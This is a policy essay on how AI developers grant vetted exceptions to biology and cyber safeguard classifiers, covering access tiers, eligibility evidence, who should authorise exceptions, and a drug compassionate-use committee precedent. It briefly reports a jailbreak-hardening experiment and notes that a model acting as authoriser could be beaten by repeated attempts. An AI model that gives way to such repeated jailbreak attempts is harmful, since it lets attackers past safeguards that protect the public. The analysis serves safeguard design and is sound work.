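Anthropic's biology safeguards started narrow, became broad, and have since been partly narrowed. In 2025 the company aimed its classifiers at a small number of weapons-related uses. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic told TIME (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*) that the company was trying to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses. Anthropic also argued at the time that a narrow rule gives fewer people a motive to look for a way around it.

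Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers that sent almost every biology question to the weaker Opus 5 instead. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company knew this would frustrate legitimate users. Developing a precise classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's "constitution", the list of rules that separates permitted from restricted content. It described harmless uses in detail, asked internal and outside experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model fell by about 85%. The change mainly helped people with everyday questions, such as how to read a lab result, and healthcare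 professionals with clinical questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so professional biologists still needed a separate access programme. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but published no figure for how much of this content it missed.

Later in 2026, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported a 60% cut in false positives from the cyber safeguards. Part of the cut came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in software, though not write exploits for them, so some requests that the old safeguards blocked on purpose are now allowed. The announcement also describes the figure as about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The figure is therefore not a clean measure of how much more accurate the classifiers have become.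 Requests for penetration testing and exploit writing still go to weaker models. Because Fable 5.1 has greater cyber ability than Opus 5, Anthropic also kept a wider safety margin for it, so its safeguards remain more likely to trigger.

Reducing false blocks can conflict with stopping attacks. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic retrained a classifier on variations of known jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the rate of false blocks on a set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The company thought that adding harmless examples to the training data could probably reverse the rise.

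Some users need only a finished result, so they don't require an exception or a new rule. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run Mythos 5, a model the company otherwise restricts to vetted users, in the background. A customer submits its own code and gets back a list of flaws and suggested patches, but cannot ask the model for an exploit. Such a product suits a hospital that wants its software fixed but is of little use to a penetration tester, who has to direct the attack.

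### What 10,000 hours of vetting would achieve

Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 5,000 legitimate users, and it takes two staff hours to vet each one. If all of them apply for an exception, vetting takes 10,000 hours, or roughly six people working for a year. The developer could instead improve the classifier so that it wrongly blocks half as many people, and vet those still wrongly blocked.

Many blocked users will never apply, either because they don't know they can or because they decide that one question about a medicine isn't worth the paperwork. The table compares the two approaches if everyone applies and if only one person in five does, assuming the developer approves every legitimate applicant.

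| Approach | Everyone applies | One in five applies |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting only | 10,000 hours; 5,000 people helped | 2,000 hours; 1,000 people helped |
| Halving false blocks, then vetting | 5,000 hours plus the rewrite; 5,000 people helped | 1,000 hours plus the rewrite; 3,000 people helped |

If everyone applies, the rewrite saves time overall as long as it takes less than 5,000 hours. If one in five applies, it saves only 1,000 hours of vetting but helps three times as many people. Most of this benefit would not show up in the developer's application queue, since 2,000 of the 2,500 people the rewrite unblocks would never have applied. The rewrite also keeps working for new users, while vetting takes another two hours for each of them and more time whenever a grant comes up for renewal. If the number of blocked people fell in line with the number of blocked requests, a reduction of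 85%, as in Anthropic's biology tests, would leave 750 of the 5,000 people blocked.

The calculation leaves out harm. A looser classifier applies to everyone, including people who would have failed the vetting. Narrowing is therefore better when the classifier has learned to recognise harmless requests that it used to block. But if the developer can halve the false blocks only by letting through requests that are useful to attackers, the 10,000 hours may be worth spending.

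### Promoting, managing and denying access

*Asymmetry by Design*, from the research organisation Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), treats the choice as a question of how developers can give cyber defenders an advantage over attackers. It offers three approaches along a continuum.

Developers should make lower-risk capabilities openly available and actively encourage important defenders to adopt them. For medium-risk capabilities, they should control distribution and give certain defenders priority. For higher-risk capabilities, they should deny access by default and admit only select defenders. The choice depends on how capable the model is, what role the defenders play, and how mature their security work is.

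Promoting a use goes further than lifting a restriction on it. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software may be allowed to use a model but lack both the money and the time to do so. No exception process would address that problem, but Anthropic's $35 million fund of credits for securing open-source software does.

IAPS wants some defenders to have access even in the most restrictive case, so its "deny by default" still allows exceptions. Anthropic's prohibited category is meant to be stricter. The IAPS approach is more convincing for techniques such as hiding from antivirus software, which defenders need to reproduce to test their own systems. It is harder to name a defender who would be worse off without access to working ransomware.

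The right category for a capability also changes over time. Anthropic tried to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find, but saw a benefit in letting it find vulnerabilities that those models could. Under such a rule, a task moves from restricted to open as other models become able to do it. A developer that never revisits its categories will end up vetting people for something they can get elsewhere.

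Both schemes let the developer decide which rules may have exceptions. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose that an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, define levels of access for whole AI systems. They accept that developers can set levels faster, but object that no independent party then verifies the result.

### Strict rules or case-by-case judgement

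If a rule has no exceptions, users can find out in advance what a model will not do, and an important customer gets the same answer as a student. Staff cannot give way to a persuasive applicant because they have no power to grant exceptions, and attackers have no approved accounts to steal. ACUS warns that excusing some parties but not others can create bias or the appearance of it. Nielson and Nou add that insiders may get waivers more easily than newcomers.

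The case for exceptions is that rule writers cannot foresee every situation. After Hurricane Sandy, the Federal Transit Administration waived several requirements at once. Drones needed similar flexibility when they appeared, and Nielson and Nou point out that even in an established industry like mining, general rules do not always fit a particular site. An AI developer is even less able to anticipate everything, because its users work in every field and its models gain new abilities every few months.

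Exceptions can also make a strict default easier to keep. A developer that can exempt vetted biologists from its biology classifier is under less pressure to loosen the classifier for everyone. But it may then stop hearing about the classifier's faults. Large companies have the staff to apply for exceptions and the influence to complain, and once they are exempt, the people still blocked are mostly those the developer can easily ignore.

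Strict rules are most valuable where one wrong approval could do irreversible harm and few honest people need the forbidden help. Where many honest people need it and checks can separate them from dishonest users, refusing everyone soon does more harm than the gain in predictability justifies. Even absolute rules can change, and Anthropic says it may add or remove items in its prohibited category. But a customer who wants something in that category has to persuade the company to change the rule for everybody, which is much harder to do quietly than getting one account approved.

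## Setting eligibility criteria and checking applicants

With small changes, FDA's conditions for compassionate use become four questions about a request for an AI exception:

1. Is the need real?
2. Does the default system leave the applicant without an adequate alternative?
3. Does the benefit justify the risk to other people?
4. Would granting the exception weaken the safeguard for everyone else?

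Suppose a water company hires a six-person penetration-testing firm to attack its billing system, and a classifier blocks the exploits the testers ask for. The contract and the testers' qualifications are evidence of a real need. The firm may have an alternative if the ordinary model can do most of the work. The water company's customers benefit if the testers find a flaw before a criminal does, but they suffer if one of the testers sells it. The exception weakens the safeguard for everyone else if the model's help doesn't stay inside the firm. For example, if the firm built a public chatbot on its approved account, anyone the classifier had blocked could use that instead.

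Most of what OpenAI and Anthropic ask applicants for relates to at least one of these four questions, though neither company organises its application process around them.

### Evidence of need in the cyber programmes

Being blocked is weak evidence that an applicant needs an exception. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the generally available Claude models block most cyber work, so the classifiers will block both a curious teenager and a professional tester. Anthropic therefore asks for other evidence, and progressively more of it across its three tiers.

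For Defense Access, the lowest tier, Anthropic verifies the applicant's identity and asks for a description of the security work. An individual shows an original government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. The evidence of need is mostly the applicant's own account. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

Red Team Access is for organisations whose staff attack systems with permission, and here the applicant has to supply outside evidence. An established testing firm needs one proof in its own name, such as a recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws or a recognised testing accreditation. If the six-person firm has none of these, Anthropic asks it for all of the following:

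- a business registration at least one year old;
- public information about its testing services;
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security;
- a redacted statement of work, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

A company's in-house team must show that the company has a security programme, name the team's leader, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The team also needs certificates, published work or a redacted test report. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. It aims to finish these reviews within two weeks, but high demand has slowed them.

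The top tier, Specialized Access, covers attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and the US government takes part in the reviews. Applicants must list the activities they can't accomplish with Red Team Access, which is the most explicit test of alternatives in either company's cyber programme. Operating critical infrastructure does not qualify an organisation by itself. But according to an early October version of the rules, Anthropic moves members of Project Glasswing, its earlier scheme for organisations that secure critical software, into this tier without reapproval for current models, so they don't have to show that a lower tier would be inadequate.

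OpenAI publishes less detail about the proof it wants for Daybreak. It may ask about an organisation's cybersecurity capabilities, the defensive work it plans, and the account it will use. Individuals must be at least 18 and can apply only for Daybreak Blue, although OpenAI says some individuals may hold Daybreak Red "as an exception". Organisations with Daybreak Red need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialised model.

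One of OpenAI's criteria is the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. This would favour someone who maintains widely used free software over a tester with a single client, even if both were equally trustworthy. OpenAI does not explain how it weighs this benefit against risk.

Whether an applicant has an adequate alternative also changes with each new model. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for anyone without Red. A Blue user must therefore choose between a newer model and a more permissive one. If the permissive model can do the job, the user has an adequate alternative to Red. The same user may need to apply again when attackers start using something better.

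### Keeping the help inside the organisation

An exception weakens the default safeguard if blocked users can get the same help through an approved user. OpenAI limits approved users of Daybreak to internal use and forbids them from reselling access or building it into products for their customers. It directs companies that plan to do so to a separate partner programme.

Anthropic also limits approved users to internal work at first. Red Team Access alone therefore does not cover the six-person firm's testing of the water company's systems, because that is work for a customer. The firm needs a second approval to run a "managed service", in which its own staff operate the model and the customer receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications in about a week.

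Companies with Defense Access can also apply to offer a product that customers use without directing the model or seeing its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. This distinction makes sense because a customer who can type any request in effect gets the exception without applying for it.

### Anthropic's five grounds for refusal

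In the early October version of its rules, Anthropic listed five factors that could keep an organisation out:

1. **The nature of the work.** The programme is for defence, and a business that mainly does something else may be ineligible.
2. **Verification.** Anthropic must be able to confirm who the organisation is and what it does.
3. **The environment.** Anthropic considers local law and regulation, the risk that someone diverts the capabilities, and the risk that someone compels the organisation to give up its access.
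4. **The ultimate customer.** Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that primarily serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass on or repurpose the capabilities.
5. **The tier.** Requirements rise with the level of access.

An honest applicant can fix some of these problems but not others. A firm that fails verification can send better documents, but a firm in a country whose government might seize its access can't do much about that, however good its record. Refusing it may still be reasonable, because the harm from a seized account doesn't depend on whether the firm gave it up willingly. The reviewer should make clear in the record that a refusal on this ground isn't a judgment of the firm's honesty.

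The ground about customers is a reason for caution but does not bar government work. Anthropic's later text sets separate requirements for government red teams that want Red Team Access. It no longer lists the five grounds, so applicants have less guidance on why they might fail. It states that they can reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence.

### The life-science programmes

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes an earlier scheme for biologists, which was open only to "select institutions" with OpenAI service agreements. Institutions requested an application from their account representative, and OpenAI considered each applicant's biosafety and security controls and intended use. Approved users got more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but OpenAI still blocked help with weapons.

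The newer application form, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, requires the applicant's identity, affiliation and authority to apply for the organisation. The research purpose must also fit the institution's mission. This is useful because a reviewer can compare the request with what the institution is publicly known to do. A request for help with vaccine design is easier to understand from a children's hospital than from a property company. The form covers OpenAI's general models. Organisations that want GPT-Rosalind, a model for frontier life-science research, apply through a separate process.

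Anthropic gives vetted biologists access to Mythos 5.1 through its Life Sciences Verification Program. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as the public Fable 5.1 but has more permissive safeguards. By August 2026 Anthropic had enrolled the first participants, and other researchers in biology and chemistry had to use its Opus models instead. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1 in September, it gave no detailed eligibility criteria and said that only a set of US organisations had access so far.

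Whether Opus is an adequate alternative depends on the work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of multi-step scientific tasks, Anthropic reported 52.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.0% for Opus 5. The test covers more than biology, and Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, so the gap for a working biologist today may be quite different. The gap may not matter to someone who wants help drafting a regulatory filing.

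Anthropic has also tied exceptions to research grants. In July 2026 it invited proposals on rare diseases and told applicants that projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers "may be eligible for exemptions". Unlike most applications for standing access, a grant application gives the reviewer a specific project to judge.

The table compares what the programmes ask for.

| Programme | Who can apply | Evidence of identity and purpose | Security controls |
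|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations, governments | Identity or trust information; planned defensive work | Not itemised in the general guidance |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Businesses and enterprises | As for Blue, for advanced testing and vulnerability research | Not itemised; GPT-6 Cyber has a required security setup |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID or business details; description of the work | Multi-factor login; access keys replaced weekly (stricter from December 15, 2026) |
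| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Business details and outside proof of testing work | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, network controls, background checks |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems; work that Red Team Access can't support | As for Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and malware protection |
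| OpenAI biology access | Organisations | Identity, affiliation, authority to apply; purpose that fits the institution's mission | Misconduct reporting, insider-risk controls, a named person in charge |
| Anthropic life sciences | Life-science professionals; US organisations first | No detailed list in the September announcement | No detailed list in the September announcement |

For most of the controls in the Anthropic rows, the applicant attests that they are in place. A false attestation gives Anthropic grounds to withdraw access, but an attestation is weaker evidence than an inspection.

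### The Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework

Both companies decide on access to models they run themselves. Many specialised biology models come from universities and small research groups, which can also give users a copy to keep. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes rules for such tools. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats, published it in January 2026.

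Under the framework, the strictness of the check depends on how dangerous the tool is and how much of it the user receives. A user who receives the full model gets its code, training data and weights (the numbers learned in training). A user with access through an application programming interface (API) sends requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers.

| Risk level and example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
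|---|---|---|
| 1, very low: predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low: a general model of proteins or genomes, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium: designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high: trained on genomes of dangerous pathogens, with new laboratory data on what variants do | The same, with a specific project that requires the tool | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

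From level 2 upwards, the requirement is one step lower for API access, because the developer can monitor an API and keep its safeguards in place. Someone with the full model can remove the safeguards and share the result, and the developer can't get the model back.

Carter and Butchello set a tool's level by asking how much its abilities would help someone misuse biology. They then consider whether the level may need to be higher because of new experimental data, the ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature, or the ability to work across many organisms. They concede that best practices for this assessment don't exist yet, and that a proper assessment needs knowledge of weapons development that most tool developers lack.

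Each further requirement for users adds to the earlier checks. To establish that a user is identifiable and legitimate, a developer can automatically check an email address or phone number and confirm a link to a relevant institution or group. If the user must also have a reason, the developer verifies identity more firmly, by video call or government ID, and looks for signs that the person belongs to the scientific community, such as publications. If the user must have a specific project, the developer checks its funding or institutional support, or contacts a colleague who knows the plans.

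These checks resemble the ones that synthetic DNA companies run on their customers. Those companies check further when an order is dangerous, and often want signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello ask for less because an AI tool supplies a design and no physical material. They would accept a reasonable explanation in place of a missing credential, since the usual signs of legitimacy favour people at rich, established institutions.

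The framework suggests that the AI companies' programmes should ask for a good reason even when the user never receives the model itself. OpenAI does this by comparing a biologist's purpose with the institution's mission. A general-purpose model that can help with many kinds of biology also has at least one of the features that raise a tool's risk level.

### Lessons from six case studies

Before writing the framework, Carter and Butchello interviewed people at six organisations that ran managed access or were considering it. The organisations were two US national laboratories, a small foundation, a small international organisation that had studied DNA screening, an international vaccine collaboration, and a funder that also develops biology models.

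Cost was a much bigger problem for the small organisations. The international organisation expected to spend staff time on every user it verified, and possibly legal fees on data agreements. The foundation had already paid lawyers to reconcile the wishes of the people who supplied its data. The national laboratories had the computers, lawyers and established procedures for checking collaborators, so they reported no such problem. But one interviewee warned that platforms run by US organisations might not suit resources meant for users around the world.

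The foundation had no formal method for checking users because it mostly dealt with people it already knew. Carter and Butchello suggest that a platform could build on such familiarity by treating membership of a research network, or support from a common funder, as evidence of legitimacy. This approach works less well for a company like Anthropic or OpenAI, which receives applications from strangers.

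Most of the organisations had little guidance in judging how dangerous their tools were. The exception was a national laboratory whose government sponsor told it to restrict access to its model, which predicts how epidemics would spread through the US population. When a federal agency asks a question, the laboratory runs the model itself and briefs the agency on the results. Outsiders don't need to use the model, so the laboratory has less need to check users. However, this arrangement creates a bottleneck, because each run takes a great deal of computing power. The laboratory also has few journals to publish in, because most want the model to be open.

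Several interviewees asked for standard licences and shared methods of assessing risk, which is useful evidence of what a small developer will find hard. The case studies are much weaker evidence about whether vetting prevents misuse. Some of the organisations had not finished designing their systems, and Carter and Butchello give no figures for refused applicants or for misuse by approved ones.

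### What happens when 1,010 people apply

Suppose 1,010 people apply for an exception and ten of them intend misuse. Suppose also that a check stops nine of the ten but wrongly rejects 50 of the 1,000 honest applicants.

The developer's check correctly identifies 90% of dishonest applicants and 95% of honest ones. When 1,000 honest and 10 dishonest people apply, the developer approves 951, one of whom is dishonest, and rejects 59. Of those rejected, 50 (about 85%) are honest, because honest applicants outnumber dishonest ones by a hundred to one.

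The next table adds a looser and a tighter check. All the figures are invented.

| Check | Dishonest applicants approved | Honest applicants rejected | Honest share of all rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 3 | 10 | 59% |
| Original | 1 | 50 | 85% |
| Tighter | 0 | 200 | 95% |

The original check stops two more dishonest applicants than the looser one but rejects 40 more honest ones, or 20 for each dishonest applicant stopped. The tighter check stops the last dishonest applicant but rejects another 150 honest ones. It is therefore worth using only if approving one dishonest applicant does more harm than wrongly rejecting 150 honest ones.

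Turning away 150 testing teams may be justified when the work involves attacks on a power grid, but that is doubtful for malware analysis, where much of what an attacker would gain is already available elsewhere. This is a good argument for tiers, because a single check for all cyber work would be too strict for malware analysis or too loose for power grid attacks.

A high share of honest people among the rejected does not prove that the check is bad. If 100 of 1,100 applicants were dishonest and the error rates stayed the same, the check would stop 90 of them and reject the same 50 honest applicants. Only 36% of the rejected would be honest, but ten dishonest applicants would get in instead of one. The developer never learns the true number of dishonest applicants, so it can't work out the check's error rates from the number of rejections alone.

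Letting rejected applicants reapply also changes the result. If everyone the original check rejects applies once more, and the second decision is independent of the first, the average number of honest applicants shut out falls from 50 to 2.5, while the average number of dishonest ones admitted rises from 1 to 1.9. Real decisions are not independent, so these figures probably overstate the benefit. An honest firm with no certificates will fail again for the same reason, and a dishonest one may have learned which document to forge. A reviewer should therefore see the earlier application and ask what has changed.

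The arithmetic also assumes that dishonest applicants are all alike. The nine the check stops will tend to be careless, while the one who gets through is more likely to have registered a company a year earlier and hired two certified testers, and may be capable of more damage than the other nine together. An approval for Red Team Access can also cover up to 75 people.

### What identity checks cannot show

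OpenAI makes approved Daybreak users agree not to do dual-use cyber work with malicious intent, without authorisation or beyond the authorisation they have. A passport establishes who an applicant is, but not whether they will keep to any of these terms. Certificates and past test reports show that a tester can do the work and has done it for real clients. That makes an honest purpose more likely, but it also shows that the tester has the skills an attacker would need. An in-house team can confirm that someone will approve each test in advance, but this is a promise about tests that haven't been planned yet.

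An applicant's purpose can also change after an honest application. A testing firm may get a new owner, or lose its main client and accept work it would once have refused. OpenAI requires biology customers to report material changes to the information in their applications, and treats failing to report them as a breach of contract. Honest laboratories will report when their projects shift, but those with something to hide won't, so the developer needs another way to find out, such as asking for the evidence again when a grant comes up for renewal.

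The developer checks the organisation and the applicant, which leaves another gap because colleagues may do most of the work. Anthropic lets administrators add users without a new application. In the two higher tiers, new users must belong to the team named in the application and meet the security requirements, including background checks. But on a Team plan with Defense Access, every user gets the exception automatically, including any who do no security work.

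OpenAI puts more of this responsibility on the employer. Its biology customers declare that they have channels for reporting misconduct and a named person who watches for insider threats, and they must report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. An employer is better placed than a developer to notice when an employee starts working odd hours on an unassigned project. But the 24-hour period begins only when someone suspects misuse, and in a three-person laboratory, the person watching for insider threats may be the one misusing the account.

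## Choosing who authorises an exception

Once an application is complete, someone has to decide whether to believe it and whether the risk is worth taking. A good authoriser knows enough to recognise a dangerous request, gains nothing from approving or refusing it, and decides while the help is still useful. It must also be accountable for its mistakes and able to refuse an important customer. Each of the six candidates in the table fails to meet at least one of these requirements.

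| Authoriser | Knowledge | Independence | Speed | Accountability | Resistance to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety staff | Strong on misuse, weaker on the applicant | Limited: the developer employs them | Hours to days | To the developer's managers | Moderate, since managers can overrule them |
| Developer's sales staff | Strong on the customer, weak on misuse | Very low: they gain from approvals | Hours | Mainly for revenue | Weak |
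| Administrator at the customer | Strong on colleagues, weak on misuse | None from the applicant | Minutes | To the employer, and to the developer by contract | Weak against their own bosses |
| Independent committee | Broad, if the developer briefs it well | High, if outsiders choose the members | Days | Through published reasons and results | Strong |
| Government body | Strong on hostile states, uneven on AI | High from the developer, low from politicians | Days to months | To courts and legislators, if the law provides for it | Strong against companies |
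| The AI model | Sees the request but can't check the facts | Low: the developer trains it | Seconds | None of its own | Weak against repeated attempts |

### The developer's staff and its model

Safety staff know what the classifier is meant to stop and have seen how real attackers phrase their requests. They can judge, for example, whether an ordinary penetration test requires staying hidden on a client's network for six months. But they have more incentive to refuse than to approve. They will be blamed if they approve a request that ends in a ransomware attack, while an honest tester whom they wrongly refuse usually goes away. Without review, they will probably refuse too often, so someone should check a sample of their refusals as well as their approvals.

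Sales staff should supply facts to whoever decides on an exception, but should not have a vote. An account manager may have visited the customer, met its head of security and read the contract, and so can answer in an hour a question that would take a stranger days. But Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, point out that an access arrangement can bring in paying customers while also making malicious users more capable. The new customers would affect sales staff's pay, while the staff might never hear about the malicious users. In Anthropic's cyber programme, the account team's published role begins after approval, when it links a customer's cloud account to the contract.

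Letting the AI model decide would be by far the fastest option. It could consider every request in context, at any hour, and apply the same standard to a student and a bank. But it could not check that a request had come from the bank, and an applicant could keep trying. If the model wrongly approved one in 200 dishonest requests, someone who sent 500 independent versions would have about a 92% chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.995^500). A human reviewer would have stopped believing the applicant by the tenth version. A developer could reduce this problem by giving the model a record of earlier attempts. Even then, nobody outside the company could hold the model responsible for its decision.

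A model is more useful for preparing the file than for authorising the exception. It can compare a firm's registration date with its claimed history, or flag that two applicants have submitted the same test report. A person can then check those points and sign the decision.

### Delegating the choice of people

An AI developer is unlikely to know that a bank's malware analyst moved to marketing last week, but the bank's administrator might. Anthropic therefore approves the organisation and lets its administrators choose who gets access. If an employee is still blocked after the organisation is approved, Anthropic tells them to check whether their administrator has given them access.

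The developer decides whether the bank is a genuine organisation doing defensive work, and the administrator decides which employees need the exception for their jobs. The administrator cannot widen the exception, so nobody at the bank can use it for work outside the approved tier.

Anthropic uses the same division for a discounted plan for scientists, although the plan involves no exception to its safeguards. Anthropic verifies the head of an academic or non-profit laboratory, who can then add the lab's researchers.

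Delegating to an administrator saves time and uses the best available knowledge about individual employees. But the administrator works for the applicant, and may add a whole department to avoid complaints or be unable to refuse the chief executive. In a two-person firm, the administrator may also be the main user, in which case delegation adds no check.

The problem grows if the customer both selects the users and investigates their suspected misuse. This could happen under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keep a customer's data in cloud storage that the customer controls and by default leave any human review to the customer. At a large bank, the security team can choose users and an internal audit team can review their conduct. A small firm may not have enough people to separate these roles, which is a reason for the developer to approve each user itself.

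The developer should also know who at the customer is accountable. A company that wants approval to do cyber work for its own clients must give Anthropic the name and title of the officer who signs off on the application. A similar rule for administrators would make it harder for people to assume that someone else had checked the list of users.

### The Compassionate Use Advisory Committee

The Compassionate Use Advisory Committee (CompAC) shows how outsiders can take part in individual decisions without delaying them for months. NYU Langone Health's *Section of Medical Ethics Compassionate Use Advisory Committee* describes CompAC as the first independent body of its kind to advise on allocating drugs in development.

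In early 2015, Janssen had very little daratumumab to spare because the drug was complicated to make and the company needed it for clinical trials and larger access programmes. Early results were promising, so Janssen expected many requests for it. Drug companies were also facing public anger over how they handled such requests. MacCracken, Kearns and Caplan, in *A Pioneering Industry-Academia Collaboration Celebrates 10 Years*, describe the case of Josh Hardy, whose doctor's request for another company's drug led to intense media pressure on that company.

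Janssen asked New York University (NYU) for help because Arthur Caplan, the head of its medical ethics division, had worked on the allocation of donated organs. Caplan told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he first thought the company was trying to "outsource a problem", but he later believed that it wanted to help patients.

NYU chose the members and ran the committee, as Caplan, Bateman-House and Waldstreicher (2019) report in *A Pilot Experiment in Responding to Individual Patient Requests for Compassionate Use*. The ten members came from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Poland and Lebanon, and included doctors, bioethicists and patient representatives. Caplan chaired the committee and Bateman-House was his deputy, but neither voted. About a quarter of the people NYU approached declined to serve, knowing that they might have to turn down dying patients. Those who accepted studied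 the disease, practised on mock cases, then tried out their principles on real cases while Janssen still made the decisions alone.

The pilot began on May 7, 2015. A request went through these steps:

1. The patient's doctor applied to Janssen, whose medical team screened the request. It redirected patients who could join a trial or try an approved treatment, and refused those for whom it considered the drug too risky.
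2. The remaining requests went to the committee on a standard form. The file left out the names of the patient and doctor, and the patient's country, race, ethnicity and gender. It kept the patient's age and medical history, and noted whether anyone depended solely on the patient.
3. For each weekly meeting, the organisers selected three voters, to represent the clinical, ethical and patient perspectives. They withheld the voters' names until the day before, so that nobody could lobby them.
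4. The committee discussed the case in an open session with Janssen's medical staff. The three voters then met in a closed session and could recommend approval, recommend refusal or ask for more information.
5. Janssen received the recommendation within five business days of the referral and made the final decision. In an emergency, the chair and deputy chair could hear a case within 24 hours.

The committee considered and rejected two simpler methods. A lottery would have ignored differences in patients' health, which affected how suitable the drug was for them. First-come, first-served would have favoured patients who could easily reach good hospitals and whose doctors knew more about new drugs.

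The committee asked whether the drug was likely to cause unacceptable harm, whether evidence suggested that it could help, and whether the patient was strong enough to benefit. Daratumumab took about two weeks to work, for example, so the committee ruled out people who would not live that long. If two patients were equally suitable and there was too little drug for both, it could consider a large difference in age, sole responsibility for dependants, past participation in a trial, or an unusually heavy burden of illness. It did not ask about income, occupation or marriage.

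CompAC recommended 60 of the 76 US requests it reviewed. Janssen approved all 60, plus two more after appeals. Johnson & Johnson's *The Compassionate Use Advisory Committee* gives worldwide figures for the 19-month pilot:

| Stage | Requests |
|---|---|
| Received by Janssen | 324 |
| Excluded by Janssen's screening | 144 |
| Evaluated by CompAC | 180 |
| Recommended by CompAC | 163 |
| Approved by Janssen | 165 |

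Janssen's own screening therefore stopped 144 requests, while the committee declined to recommend only 17. Of the 144, 56 came from patients who could use a trial, a group programme or an approved treatment. Another 62 had an unfavourable or unknown balance of benefit and risk. Janssen made these judgements itself, although they were the ones where an outside opinion would have been most valuable.

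If the worldwide total includes the 76 US requests, CompAC recommended 103 of the 104 from other countries. Two changes probably explain much of the difference. The shortage eased soon after the US approved the drug in November 2015, and the committee had agreed to recommend every patient who qualified for one of Janssen's group programmes but could not join because it was full.

The law left the final decision with Janssen, which consistently followed the committee's advice. The pilot therefore gives no evidence of what would happen if a committee recommended something the company strongly opposed. CompAC also had little chance to learn from its recommendations. It repeatedly asked how patients had fared, but Janssen could tell it only how many doctors had requested further supplies, a rough sign of how many patients were still alive.

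An outside firm concluded that the pilot had met its aim of assessing requests equitably. According to MacCracken and colleagues, Johnson & Johnson, which pays for the committee's staff, then began reviewing most requests itself. The company now sends the committee only unusual requests and consults it on the criteria for each new drug.

That later arrangement suits AI developers better than the original. CompAC averaged about two cases a week during the pilot, while a developer may receive hundreds. Many of the committee's hardest choices also came from scarcity, such as whether to hold back a dose in case a stronger candidate applied the following week. A developer doesn't face that scarcity, so it can reasonably take applications in the order they arrive.

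Blinding is only partly possible, because someone has to know which company is applying in order to verify it. But once one employee has done that, a second can assess the proposed work without seeing the company's name or how much it spends.

### Government approval in 2026

In June 2026, the US government began to influence which customers could use particular AI models. On June 2, an executive order directed agencies to build a framework for vetting models before release. On June 12, before that framework existed, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department's order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic withdrew both models from the public.

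Two weeks later, a government letter allowed the company to release Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, as Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that OpenAI was the first American AI company the government had asked in advance to restrict a launch.

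Accounts differ on how much power the government had over which customers got access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). The company told Fortune (2026) that it shared names and the government gave feedback, which is a milder process. The difference matters less if OpenAI would have dropped any company the government objected to. The restriction was brief, since the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch in July.

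The US government has kept a role in some of the continuing programmes. For Specialized Access, the top tier of its cyber programme, Anthropic reviews every new organisation "in depth in collaboration with the US government". Anthropic also developed its biology access programme with the government, and is coordinating with it on extending Mythos 5.1 to more organisations in the US and abroad. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company provides the newer Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations. Anthropic has not said whether the government can veto an applicant or only advise on one.

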